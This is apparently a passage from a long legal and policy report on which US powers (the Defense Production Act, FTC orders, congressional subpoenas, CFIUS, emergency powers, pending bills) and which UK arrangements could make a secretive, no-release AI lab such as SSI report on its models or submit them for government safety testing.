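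Congress passed the Act to boost production for the Korean War, according to Bloomberg Government's *The Cold War Era Law at the Center of Hegseth’s Anthropic Threat* (2026). The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) explains that three parts of it remain in force. Title I lets the president require companies to accept government contracts and perform them first. Title III lets him offer loans, purchases and other financial help. Title VII contains definitions and other powers, including section 705 on gathering information and section 708 on voluntary agreements.

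### Is the Act in force in December 2026?

The Act's main powers are in force until 11 December. Congress has renewed them at least 53 times, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, but has sometimes been late, and the powers lapsed in October 2025. In November Congress extended them to 30 January 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025). The annual defence bill then extended them to 30 September.

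The latest extension of the DPA is in H.R. 6500, a stopgap budget law that Trump signed on 2 September. The White House's short notice of the signing, *Congressional Bill H.R. 6500 Signed into Law* (2026), doesn't mention the DPA, but The Trucker's *Surface transportation among projects funded by new CR signed by Trump* (2026) lists defence production among the authorities that the law extended. A draft from a month before the signing, the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), changes the DPA's expiry date to 11 December. The administration has also continued to use the Act, announcing in October that DPA funding would increase fuel refining, according to CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act to boost U.S. gas*.

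The Act's main powers will lapse again, as they did in 2025, unless Congress extends them beyond 11 December. It could do so in this year's defence bill, which it has not finished, or in another stopgap law. The White House budget office has asked for a stopgap lasting until 31 March, the law firm Akin reports in *Stuffed Agenda, Unfinished Approps* (2026).

Sections 707 and 708 would survive a lapse because neither has an expiry date. Section 707 protects companies from liability for obeying an order under the Act. Section 705 gives the president power to obtain information while the Act is in effect "and for a period of two years thereafter". Officials could therefore argue that they may still demand reports after a lapse, but the general expiry clause covers section 705, and a lab would probably contest this.

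A pending bill, H.R. 7688, would extend the expiring powers to September 2031. A House committee approved it by 41 votes to 0 in April, but by mid-August nobody had introduced a companion bill in the Senate.

### Title I and a model that nobody can buy

Under Title I, a government department can place a "rated order", which a company must normally accept and fill ahead of its other orders. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, runs the main rated-order system for industrial goods. Wilful refusal is a crime punishable by a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. The fine is trivial for a lab with billions of dollars, so the threat of prison for its executives is the stronger deterrent.

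Under 15 CFR 700.13(c), a company may refuse some orders, and two of the exceptions fit a no-release lab well. A company may refuse an order for an item it does not supply. It may also refuse an order for an item it produces only for its own use, if it has filled no orders for that item in the past two years. SSI has no known customers, so it could probably rely on both exceptions.

A single sale could weaken the second exception. A company that has sold some of the item must accept rated orders up to the quantity or the share of its output that it sold in those two years, whichever is greater. Suppose a lab let an electricity company use its model for 200 hours, which was then 1 per cent of the model's total running time. If the lab now runs the model for 100,000 hours a year, the government could apparently claim 1 per cent of that, or 1,000 hours, which is enough for a serious test.

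Unpaid access might count too, because the rule also covers suppliers that have "provided similar services". If the model that the investor Martin Casado tried in August was SSI's, government lawyers could cite his trial as evidence that the company has provided such a service. But a private trial for one investor is weak evidence, and it would entitle the government to very little time with the model.

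The first exception is also narrower for services than for items. Under it, a company can refuse to provide a service only if it cannot perform it. Any lab that can run its model can run an official's prompts through it, so the lab could not use this exception to refuse an order for that service. It could still use the second exception, because it runs prompts only for itself.

Both exceptions apply "unless otherwise directed by Commerce", so the department could override them by directing a lab to accept an order. It could also change the regulation without going to Congress. The Act itself contains no exception for goods a company makes for its own use, and it lets the president require performance from "any person he finds to be capable" of it. CAISI and BIS are both part of Commerce, so the testers would not have to persuade another department to help.

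An order to a lab with no product would still stretch Title I. Priority normally means a factory fills the army's order before a civilian one. SSI has no civilian orders to delay, and nobody knows the fair price of a week's access to its model. A court might conclude that the government was using a purchasing law to carry out a safety inspection.

Title I also lets the president allocate materials, services and facilities. The Congressional Research Service says he must first find that the material is scarce, critical and essential to national defence, and that the government cannot meet its needs without causing appreciable hardship in the civilian market. But the Act's text requires those findings only for orders that control the "general distribution" of a material in the marketplace, so an order to one lab about a model that isn't on the market might not require them. "Allocation" would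 be a strange word for such an order, though, because there is no supply to share out.

H.R. 7688 would allow the president to invoke Title I only for a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency. The restriction may be weaker than it sounds, because several dozen declared national emergencies are usually in force at once. An emergency declared over foreign cyberattacks, for instance, might support an order about a model that is good at hacking.

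Title III gives the government no power to compel a lab to give access. The government could offer to buy testing time, but SSI has raised so much money that a fee would be unlikely to persuade it.

### Does running a test count as an inspection?

Section 705 fits the work of a testing institute better than Title I does. It lets the president demand information and reports, take sworn testimony, and inspect the "books, records, and other writings, premises or property" of any person. The lab doesn't need to sell anything. Officials must first define the scope and purpose of the inquiry and confirm that no government agency or other responsible source already has adequate data. The second condition should be easy to meet for SSI, which has published almost nothing.

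BIS has long used section 705 to conduct compulsory surveys of ordinary manufacturers. In November 2026, the Pentagon and BIS announced a survey of about 500 manufacturing entities on obstacles to 3D printing for defence. Newsroom America categorised the announcement under the DPA, but its summary does not give the survey's legal basis.

The government could survey AI labs to learn how many checkpoints each lab holds, where it keeps them, who can use them and what results its own tests produced. Most of that information is already in the lab's records. Tests by government staff are harder to justify under section 705.

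Testing a model is arguably a form of inspection. The weights are files that the lab owns and keeps on its disks, but an inspector who opened one would see billions of numbers and learn almost nothing about what the model can do. Running the model is the only practical way to inspect it. In *Dow Chemical Co. v. United States* (1986), the Supreme Court let the Environmental Protection Agency photograph a chemical plant from an aeroplane, although the relevant law did not mention aerial photography. The Court reasoned that an agency with a general power to inspect does not need Congress to list every technique.

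However, the other items listed in section 705, such as books and records, already exist, whereas a test creates new information. Testing also uses the lab's chips and its engineers' time, and the engineers may have to build a test harness. If evaluators want a version without safeguards, the lab may have to alter its model for them. By contrast, the aerial photography in the Dow case required no action from the company.

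Whether section 705 covers a test also depends on the test's purpose. A demand under that section must help officials enforce or administer the DPA, which includes studying whether American industry can support national defence. A test of how well a model finds flaws in military software could serve that purpose. A test of whether the model would help a terrorist make a pathogen has a weaker connection to industrial capacity, although the Act's definition of national defence includes homeland security. CAISI's demand would be easier to defend legally if it wrote the test plan as a study of what the model could contribute to defence and how reliably, and reported any dangers it found along the way.

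If a person ignores a subpoena under section 705, a federal court can order that person to testify or produce documents. The Act provides no similar court order for inspections. If SSI turned officials away in Palo Alto, they would have to seek a warrant or ask prosecutors to bring a criminal case. Either would take time, and the lab could continue training meanwhile. A subpoena for existing test logs would be much easier to enforce, and the OpenAI investigations showed that logs can be very informative.

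### Section 708 and voluntary agreements

Section 708 lets companies make government-approved agreements to help provide for national defence. Discussions between competitors can break competition law, and these agreements give the participants a legal defence. In June 2026 Trump invoked section 708 for munitions makers. According to CBS News' *Trump invokes Defense Production Act to boost weapons manufacturing*, a Pentagon official said he wanted companies to discuss "nasty issues in the supply chain or industrial base" together. Defense Daily's *Trump Leverages Defense Production Act To Boost Munitions Collaboration Within Industry* reports that the plan took nine months to prepare.

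AI developers could use such an agreement to settle on common tests or share warnings about dangerous behaviour. It might also protect them from a competition case if they agreed with each other to limit development in the way Pachocki proposed.

SSI could decline to join a section 708 agreement. The legal protection is valuable only to a company that wants to coordinate with its rivals, and SSI has shown no sign of wanting to. Section 708 appeals to the government mainly because it would survive a lapse of the Act on 11 December.

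### Executive Order 14110 and the 2024 proposed rule

In Executive Order 14110, signed on 30 October 2023, President Biden directed the Commerce Department to use the DPA to require reports from companies developing, or intending to develop, "dual-use foundation models", meaning large general-purpose models that could pose serious security risks. Until Commerce wrote its own definition, the requirement covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ if the training data was mainly biological sequences. The requirement applied to training and planned training, so a lab had to report a covered model even if it did not intend to release it.

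The companies had to describe their training activities, say who owned and held the model weights, and explain how they protected those weights. They also had to report the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model behave dangerously. The order did not require them to give government staff access to their models.

It separately required owners of computing clusters with a theoretical maximum above 10²⁰ operations per second to report them. The lab with 20,000 chips in the earlier compute example has a maximum of 20,000 × 10¹⁵ = 2 × 10¹⁹ operations per second, a fifth of that threshold, so it would not have had to report its cluster. But it would have had to report a model trained on that cluster for a little over 145 days, because the run would have passed 10²⁶ operations.

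In January 2024, the White House announced that the government had used the DPA to compel developers of the most powerful systems to report vital information, particularly safety test results. BIS also ran a pilot survey that year. In September it proposed a permanent rule that would have required companies to notify it every quarter of qualifying training runs or clusters, including any planned for the next six months. BIS would then have sent each company questions to answer within 30 days. It thought no more than 15 companies would exceed the thresholds.

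For a secretive lab, the six-month forecast would have been the most important part of the rule. If the lab gave notice six months before it started the 145-day run, the government would have learned of the model about 328 days before it was finished, and CAISI could have used that time to prepare a test and negotiate access. Like any compute threshold, though, the rule could have missed a lab with more efficient methods.

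BIS never completed the rule, and President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025. An administration had been willing to use the DPA to require reporting, and companies had complied for about a year. But no court had decided whether the DPA supported the reporting duty, so it is unclear whether a lab's challenge would have succeeded.

This president or a later one could restore the reporting duty without a new law as long as section 705 remains available. The June 2026 order on frontier models would not prevent this, because it left agencies' powers under other laws intact. But the government would still get only reports, not access to a model.

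| Demand on the lab | Best basis in the DPA | Has the government required it from AI labs under the Act? | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report training plans and security measures | Section 705 | Yes, under the 2023 order | The Act must be in force, or the two-year extension must apply |
| Hand over existing test results | Section 705 | Yes, under the 2023 order | A lab that has done no tests has no results |
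| Run a test that officials choose and report the result | Section 705 | No | The lab must create information it does not have |
| Let officials query the model on the lab's computers | Section 705 inspection, or a rated order for a service | No | Unclear whether a test is an inspection; own-use exception |
| Supply a version without safeguards | A rated order | No | May require the lab to make something new |
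| Hand over a copy of the weights | A rated order, at most | No | Close to a power of requisition that Congress let expire |

The third demand may be the most useful of those that go beyond a report but stop short of full access. CAISI could write the tasks, the lab's engineers could run them, and the lab could return the full transcripts under oath, without its secrets leaving the premises. The government would have to trust the lab to use its best checkpoint and give the model enough attempts, but section 705 also lets officials question the engineers under oath about both.

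### The Pentagon's threat against Anthropic

In February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the DPA to obtain Anthropic's Claude models on the Pentagon's terms. The Pentagon wanted to use the models for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. Hegseth met the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and warned that the government could invoke the Act if he did not agree by that Friday.

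Defence officials also threatened to cancel Anthropic's contract or label the company a supply chain risk. Threatening to use both the label and the DPA was somewhat inconsistent, since the DPA is for things the country needs and the label is for suppliers it should avoid. Some experts told AP that using the DPA this way would be unprecedented and could lead to legal challenges.

The law professor Alan Rozenshtein argued in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic* (2026) that the answer depended on what the government was demanding, and that the Act's ambiguities helped both sides. An order for the existing Claude under a different contract would resemble an ordinary purchase, because Anthropic already sold Claude. An order for a Claude retrained without its restrictions would require the company to make a new product. Even the first kind of order is difficult for a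 lab like SSI, because it has no product to buy.

The Pentagon's threats against Anthropic also met political opposition. Democratic Senators Elizabeth Warren and Andy Kim objected that Congress had not passed the Act to let the administration "extort American companies", as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Threat From Hegseth Faces Democratic Criticism* (2026). They warned that misuse could destroy the Act's bipartisan support. Jennifer Huddleston of the Cato Institute called the threats an overstep by the executive branch. A government that used the Act to compel access to SSI could expect similar criticism, and it would need many of the same politicians to renew the Act.

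Amodei did not give way by the deadline of 5:01 pm on 27 February. Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced the supply chain designation, with a six-month transition. Hegseth did not carry out his threat to use the Defense Production Act.

Endrias and Rozenshtein predicted in *Pentagon's Anthropic Designation Won't Survive First Contact with Legal System* (2026) that the courts would reject the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. Anthropic sued in two courts because the government had relied on two different laws. A federal appeals court upheld the designation, but in August Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, ruled for the company. She found that officials had wanted to make a public example of Anthropic for criticising the government and had no articulable basis to believe it would sabotage its model, according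 to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the other designation by two votes to one in a case about a 2018 law on supply chain risks in federal purchasing. The majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's fear that Anthropic might alter Claude to block tasks the department considered necessary. It accepted that the company's intentions might be noble, but held that the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she did not think the law covered a contractor that was open about its restrictions.

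The case is not over, because Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear it. Seventeen former national security officials supported the request on 20 October, arguing that the Pentagon had announced its decision first and found its reasons afterwards, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. The government opposed the request on 18 November, according to Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026). Two days later, Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) judged a rehearing likely because the full court had reversed three major rulings that had favoured the executive since 2018.

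Neither ruling decided what the DPA allows, but both give some idea of how judges might approach a DPA order. The D.C. Circuit majority was willing to accept the department's judgement about a national security risk, which would help the government defend a demand for access. Judge Lin's ruling would help a lab that had publicly criticised the administration shortly before receiving the demand. A questionnaire sent to every large developer would be much easier to defend than an order sent to one company after an argument with the government.

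### Legal objections and replies

A lab would probably argue first that Congress wrote the Act to increase production, and that testing a model for danger produces nothing. Courts now decide for themselves what a statute means instead of deferring to an agency's reading, and they expect clear language from Congress before an agency claims a power of great economic importance. The lab could add that when Congress renewed the Act in 1953, it let the president's power to requisition property expire. Forcing a lab to hand over a model's weights would look a lot like requisition. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing steel mills that he said the Korean War effort needed, because Congress had not authorised the seizure.

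The government would reply that section 705 expressly allows studies of industry's ability to support national defence, and that it cannot judge this for AI without knowing what the leading models do and how reliable they are. It could add that the Act defines national defence to include protecting critical infrastructure. This is a good argument for demanding reports and existing test results. It is a weaker argument for compelling a test, and it hardly supports demanding the weights, since the government can learn what a model does without owning a copy.

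Searches raise a separate problem under the Fourth Amendment, which protects businesses as well as homes. In *Marshall v. Barlow's, Inc.* (1978), the Supreme Court held that workplace safety inspectors generally need a warrant if the owner refuses them entry. The same decision made the warrant fairly easy to get, because inspectors do not have to suspect a particular violation if they chose the business under a neutral general plan. A fixed schedule covering every company above a certain level of research spending would fit this rule well, but a sudden visit to SSI because of rumours about its model would not. Subpoenas for documents face an even lower standard and need only be relevant and reasonably limited.

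SSI would probably care most about its trade secrets. The Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984) that trade secrets can be property, so the government may have to pay if it takes them. Monsanto lost part of its case because it had submitted some data knowing that the rules allowed disclosure. SSI developed its methods under no such rules, which would strengthen its claim. But the usual remedy is compensation afterwards, and a court would be unlikely to block a test for this reason alone. Section 705 also makes it a crime for officials to wrongly disclose information that a company has asked them to keep confidential. That penalty would do little to help SSI if someone leaked a training method worth billions of dollars, so the best solution is for officials to test the model on the lab's computers without asking how it was trained.

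Finally, a lab might claim that compulsory reports force it to speak, in breach of the First Amendment. SSI's Palo Alto office is in the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court district for the western states. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), that court ruled for X against a California law that required social media companies to report publicly on how they define and handle hate speech and similar content. The judges saw those reports as forced opinions on controversial subjects. A confidential count of chips or a list of test scores is closer to the factual reporting that businesses have done for decades, and a lab expresses no view when an official types a prompt into its model. A question about how dangerous the lab believes its next model will be is more vulnerable to challenge, but BIS could leave it out and still get the facts it needs to plan a test.

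## Which other US powers could reach such a lab?

Several federal bodies could make SSI hand over documents or send its executives to testify, even though the company sells nothing. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and Congress have the broadest such powers, while CAISI has none. No existing power clearly lets officials run an unreleased model against its owner's wishes. Some proposals in Washington would require checks from the start of training, but none had become law by early December 2026.

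### The Federal Trade Commission

The FTC enforces competition and consumer protection law. One of its two main powers to demand information comes from section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it order a company to answer written questions about its "organization, business, conduct, practices, management". The FTC doesn't have to suspect an offence. The company's business only has to affect commerce, and SSI probably meets that test by hiring staff, buying chips and raising billions of dollars.

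The FTC sent section 6(b) orders to nine companies on 28 October 2026 as part of a study of personalised prices and pay. The companies had 45 days to answer and could petition to limit or cancel the orders, according to National Law Review's *FTC Launches Personalized Pricing and Compensation 6(b) Study*. The orders covered staff chats and direct messages as well as formal documents. A similar order to SSI could cover messages its engineers sent each other after an internal test went wrong.

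Such an order would not have to concern consumers. In January 2024 the FTC used section 6(b) to ask Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI about AI investments and partnerships. It could similarly ask SSI what Nvidia received for its $5 billion investment and how SSI uses Nvidia's chips. SSI would struggle to get a well-drafted order cancelled. In *United States v. Morton Salt Co.* (1950), the Supreme Court said the FTC could demand reports even out of "nothing more than official curiosity", if the demand was within its authority, reasonably specific and relevant.

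The FTC's other tool is the civil investigative demand, a form of subpoena that it uses to investigate possible lawbreaking. It can require documents, written answers, testimony and "tangible things". A disk containing a model's weights is arguably a tangible thing, but demanding one would go far beyond what the FTC has reportedly sought from AI developers. The FTC also has a right to examine and copy a company's documents during an investigation, but this is much narrower than a right to inspect a laboratory.

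The FTC is using these demands in its 2026 inquiry into AI developers. On 30 September an official described an industry-wide investigation that included Anthropic, OpenAI and METR, according to Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026). On 14 October the FTC sent Anthropic and OpenAI demands of more than 50 pages each for documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy (Curi, 2026, *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*). Twelve days later it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*). People at other AI companies received similar demands, but the FTC did not name them, so it is unclear whether SSI is involved. By 4 November the FTC had brought no case against Anthropic or OpenAI.

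Many of the incidents behind the inquiry involved unreleased models, so the FTC evidently thinks it can investigate a model that nobody can buy. Winning a case would be harder, because to prove a practice unfair the FTC must show that it causes or is likely to cause "substantial injury to consumers". The FTC could point to Hugging Face's users after the July breach. It would have a weaker case against SSI, whose public promise of a safe superintelligence is aimed mostly at investors and job applicants.

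CAISI would also need a way to take part in the FTC's investigation. The FTC can share confidential material with law enforcement agencies, but CAISI isn't one, so the FTC would probably have to engage CAISI staff as technical experts. That would let them write questions and read the answers, but it wouldn't give them access to the model.

In October the Super Intelligence Force, which FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson helps to lead, announced that all AI companies must report and fix safety incidents immediately. This duty would apply to a lab without a product, because it is triggered by an incident. However, neither Curi nor Infobae identifies a legal basis for the announcement.

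### Congressional subpoenas

A congressional committee can subpoena documents and testimony on any subject on which Congress could pass a law, including AI safety. The company doesn't need to have a product or to have done anything wrong. A committee could use a subpoena to get SSI's existing test logs and make Sutskever answer questions under oath, but not to inspect SSI's offices or make its engineers run a new test.

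SSI is more likely to receive a congressional subpoena in 2027. Democrats gain control of both chambers of Congress, and with it the subpoena power, on 3 January, according to Hendrix and Jackson (2026), in *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*. Senator Richard Blumenthal is due to chair the Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations. On 5 November he told several technology companies to produce documents on donations to President Trump's ballroom or face possible subpoenas in January, according to The Straits Times' *US senator probes tech ballroom donors and FCC chief over records*. Major companies had ignored or failed to satisfy such requests for two years, while his party could not compel them to comply.

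A refusal can lead to a criminal charge of contempt of Congress, but the Justice Department decides whether to prosecute. The Senate can also ask a federal court to order a company to comply, which takes time. A witness who does testify may still reveal little. When Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, testified in early December, he answered most questions by saying that he did not know or recall, according to thezvi. Sutskever's company has about 50 people, so he could not plausibly say the same about what it has trained.

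A congressional committee doesn't have to accept trade secrecy as a reason to withhold documents, and the Constitution protects members who disclose them in a hearing. SSI might therefore prefer a confidential test by CAISI to a subpoena. CAISI can't issue subpoenas, but a committee could ask CAISI's staff what to request.

### Foreign investors and national emergencies

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which the Treasury chairs, reviews foreign investments for national security risks. It can act when a foreign investor gains control of an American business. If the business has certain sensitive technologies, CFIUS can also act when the investor takes a smaller stake that comes with a board seat, access to private technical information or a say in important decisions. These powers apply even if the business sells nothing.

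CFIUS can demand information about an investment and approve it on conditions, such as audits or an outside monitor. It could in principle make testing by CAISI a condition, and the Commerce Department, as a member of the committee, could propose this. CFIUS can also open reviews of completed deals, as it did about two years after the Chinese company ByteDance bought the video app Musical.ly in 2017.

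It is hard to know whether CFIUS could review any investment in SSI so far. SSI's investors Nvidia, a16z and Atreides are American. DST Global, an international investment firm, also joined SSI's first funding round in 2024, but its rights in the company are not public. SSI could avoid future reviews by taking money only from Americans or by giving foreign investors no special rights.

CFIUS would keep its main powers even if Congress let much of the Defense Production Act lapse on 11 December. Its legal basis is section 721 of that Act, which has no expiry date. Its subpoenas are less secure because they rely on section 705.

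The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 gives the president much stronger tools. He must first declare a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes wholly or largely from abroad. He can then block or regulate dealings in property in which a foreigner has an interest, and require records and sworn reports about them. These powers don't depend on a lab releasing a product. In January 2024 the Commerce Department relied on emergency powers to propose that American cloud companies report foreign customers who trained certain large AI models.

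The International Emergency Economic Powers Act addresses foreign threats, and an American lab that trains a dangerous model is not one in itself. The government could argue that foreign spies want to steal the weights, but it would still need a foreign interest in the property or transaction it wanted to control. The Act mainly lets the government stop transactions, and its reporting power doesn't clearly extend to testing software. In *Learning Resources v. Trump* (2026), the Supreme Court held that the Act doesn't authorise tariffs, which suggests that it would be sceptical of an implied power to test models.

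### Patents, contracts and federal land

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets the government order an inventor to keep an invention secret if publishing it would harm national security. About 6,000 such orders are in force. The process starts with a patent application, which defence agencies may inspect for this purpose. They would see a written description, perhaps of a training method, but not a working model. If a lab keeps its methods as trade secrets and never applies for a patent, the agencies have nothing to inspect. If it did apply, the government would probably order it to keep the invention secret, and SSI already keeps its work secret without such an order.

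Conditions on federal contracts, land or computing could give testers access to everything, including the model, because a company accepts them in exchange for something it wants. Biden's January 2025 order on leasing federal land for AI data centres would have required the companies to evaluate the security risks of models developed there. The requirement depended on where a model was developed, so it would also have covered a lab with no plans to release its model. Trump revoked the order that July, before it had led to any such evaluation.

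The government could write similar terms into a contract to buy AI services, or into an agreement for time on an Energy Department supercomputer. According to CPO Magazine's *New US National Security Order Calls for Pre-Release Access and Assessment*, Collin Hogue-Spears of the software security company Black Duck says it is unresolved whether Congress will tie model reviews to eligibility for federal contracts. Such a requirement would put pressure on OpenAI or Google, but SSI has nothing to sell to the government and gets its chips from Nvidia.

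| Power | What it could obtain from SSI | What must come first | Does it need a product? | How CAISI could take part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FTC section 6(b) order | Written answers and records | A relevant question about a business that affects commerce | No | As experts for the FTC |
| FTC civil investigative demand | Documents, testimony, perhaps "tangible things" | Reason to think SSI has material relevant to a possible violation | No, but consumer harm is harder to show without one | As experts for the FTC |
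| Congressional subpoena | Documents and testimony | A subject on which Congress could legislate | No | By advising the committee |
| CFIUS review | Information; audits, visits or tests as conditions of a deal | A foreign investor with enough control or access | No | Through the Commerce Department |
| Emergency economic powers | Records and sworn reports | A declared emergency with a foreign source, and a foreign interest | No | Through the department that runs the controls |
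| Invention Secrecy Act | A description of the invention | A patent application | No | Only if a defence agency asked for advice |
| Contract, land or computing conditions | Anything SSI agrees to, including the model | SSI wants what the government offers | Usually for sales, not for land or computing | Directly, for anything CAISI itself offers |

### The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act

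Congress could give officials a right to test, which none of these powers includes. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. It would create a compulsory testing programme in the Department of Energy for AI systems trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers would have to provide code, training data, weights and other details on request. They could not deploy a system without taking part, and violators would face a fine of at least $1 million a day.

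The bill would probably cover a no-release lab, because the duty to take part falls on developers, including those that have only trained a system. The ban on deployment would not affect a lab that never deploys anything. Such a lab's best argument would be that the bill applies to systems "for use in interstate or foreign commerce" and that its model stays inside the company. That argument looks weak if the company uses the model for commercial research, since Congress's power over commerce covers much activity inside a single business.

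The compute threshold is the bigger gap. The bill would not cover the lab in the earlier example, which needed only 10²⁵ operations to match a rival's model, however dangerous its model was. The bill would also put the programme in the Energy Department rather than CAISI. That department has long experience of guarding nuclear secrets, but collecting the weights of every leading model would make it an extremely attractive target for spies. Developers can also object that barring them from deploying a model unless they take part amounts to requiring a licence.

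The Senate has not passed the bill, though a policy manager at an advocacy group that supports federal AI safety law was still following it in August 2026 (Fortune, *congress needs an ai framework now*, 2026). Like every other pending bill, it will expire when the new Congress meets on 3 January unless both chambers act first. Blumenthal could then reintroduce it as a member of the majority party.

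### Bills on CAISI and frontier developers

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would establish CAISI in law and authorise $100 million a year for it for fiscal years 2027 to 2029, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. That is ten times its present budget. CAISI would evaluate AI systems and write "voluntary guidelines", so this part of the draft would not force SSI to give it access.

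Obernolte and Trahan later split the draft into 11 bills. Those that went to the House Science Committee cleared it in July, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). The safety rules went into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, which the two representatives introduced on 23 July.

The June draft would have missed SSI, which has billions of dollars but no known revenue. Hendrix (2026), in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, summarizes the draft's safety duties as applying to companies with "$500M+ in annual revenue that have trained a frontier model". The July bill may be broader, because it bases audits and assessments on a company's "revenue and resources", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). If investors'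 money counts as a resource, SSI could be large enough to be covered.

Under the FRONTIER Act, private organisations with a government licence would review developers' practices. The commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a company's AI development if the work posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". The secretary could do this even if the company released no models, but officials would first need evidence of the danger, and at a secretive lab they might not have any. CAISI could therefore be advising the secretary about a model it hadn't tested.

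The main objection is that the bill would override state rules on AI development for three years, including frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois. Leaders of a rival House group on AI, including Democrat Ted Lieu, said the June draft could not be the basis for productive dialogue. Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing in November and a floor vote in December. On 30 November, Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, still described federal AI legislation as largely stalled.

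The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, a bill by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would be a greater threat to SSI. It would outlaw developing, as well as deploying, systems that "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities", which would make SSI's only planned product illegal. The government would still need tests to determine when a system had reached that level. Trump, who has dismissed the warnings about superintelligence as a hoax, is unlikely to sign the bill.

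### Amodei's programme

On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), the most detailed proposal so far for rules that begin before release. He says his company has long supported risk assessments for "commercially released models". He now wants a law that goes much further and requires labs to assess risks "every time they start developing a new model or attempt to deploy one internally", in the words of Deutscher (2026, *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic’s internal safety efforts*).

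Either event could happen at a lab like SSI. Amodei also calls for "rigorous, mandatory testing" by government agencies or organisations they license (WPXI, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). Under his proposal, officials could stop a company from training a model or using it internally if the risk were unacceptable (Mynavi News, *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱*, 2026). Independent evaluators would work inside every frontier company with access close to an employee's.

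According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, Amodei's fifth principle is "blocking the training or deployment of models" whose safety has not kept up with their abilities. He names CAISI as an agency that might set the capability thresholds for this, but gives no figures for them.

He would apply the law only to companies at or near the frontier, so it might not cover SSI. Officials can tell that OpenAI is at the frontier by using its products, but they would have to take SSI's word for it unless the law also covered companies based on their research spending or allowed a first test to find out whether they were at the frontier.

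Another of his principles would affect a no-release lab more than most. A company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to advance its next frontier models, although it could use the model for safety work meanwhile. If a lab always relied on its latest model to build the next one, a 60-day wait would extend each cycle from the 145-day training run in the earlier example to 205 days, about 1.4 times as long. With the efficient method, the cycle would grow from 14.5 days to 74.5, about five times as long. Unlike a company with customers, SSI could not earn money from the model during the wait.

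Anthropic is itself trying a milder version of the wait, lasting 14 days after a model finishes training. It has also delayed the main training of its next model from November to January, but neither step binds anyone else.

Critics doubt both the plan and Anthropic's commitment to it. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi supports mandatory assessments but worries that a company could satisfy the wording of the law without revealing much. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* reports that Andrew Yoon of the AI safety nonprofit CivAI thinks the waiting periods are too short. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project argue that nobody knows how to reliably determine a model's future dangers, so official approval could make dangerous work look safe.

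Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, likes much of the essay but points to Anthropic's lobbying. He says the only federal bill it has promoted was an industry draft that would have let the government block dangerous models only when catastrophic harm was imminent. He suggests writing the strong bill that Amodei describes and seeing whether Anthropic supports it.

As of early December, Amodei's programme is an outline, with no bill to enact it. Democratic leaders want AI legislation and will control both chambers from January. But Trump can veto whatever they pass, and overriding a veto would take two-thirds of each chamber.

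## What can the UK institute obtain from a lab based abroad?

UK AISI can obtain only what SSI chooses to give it. That is true of every developer, but the companies that cooperate with the institute do business in Britain, and SSI apparently does not. Since September 2026, the White House has also influenced which American models reach the institute and when.

### Agreements with four developers

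At the Bletchley Park summit in 2023, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and other companies agreed to a voluntary scheme that would let government institutes test new models before release, The Press and Journal reported. By 2024, MPs were worried about reports that the institute could not get some of those models, according to Computer Weekly.

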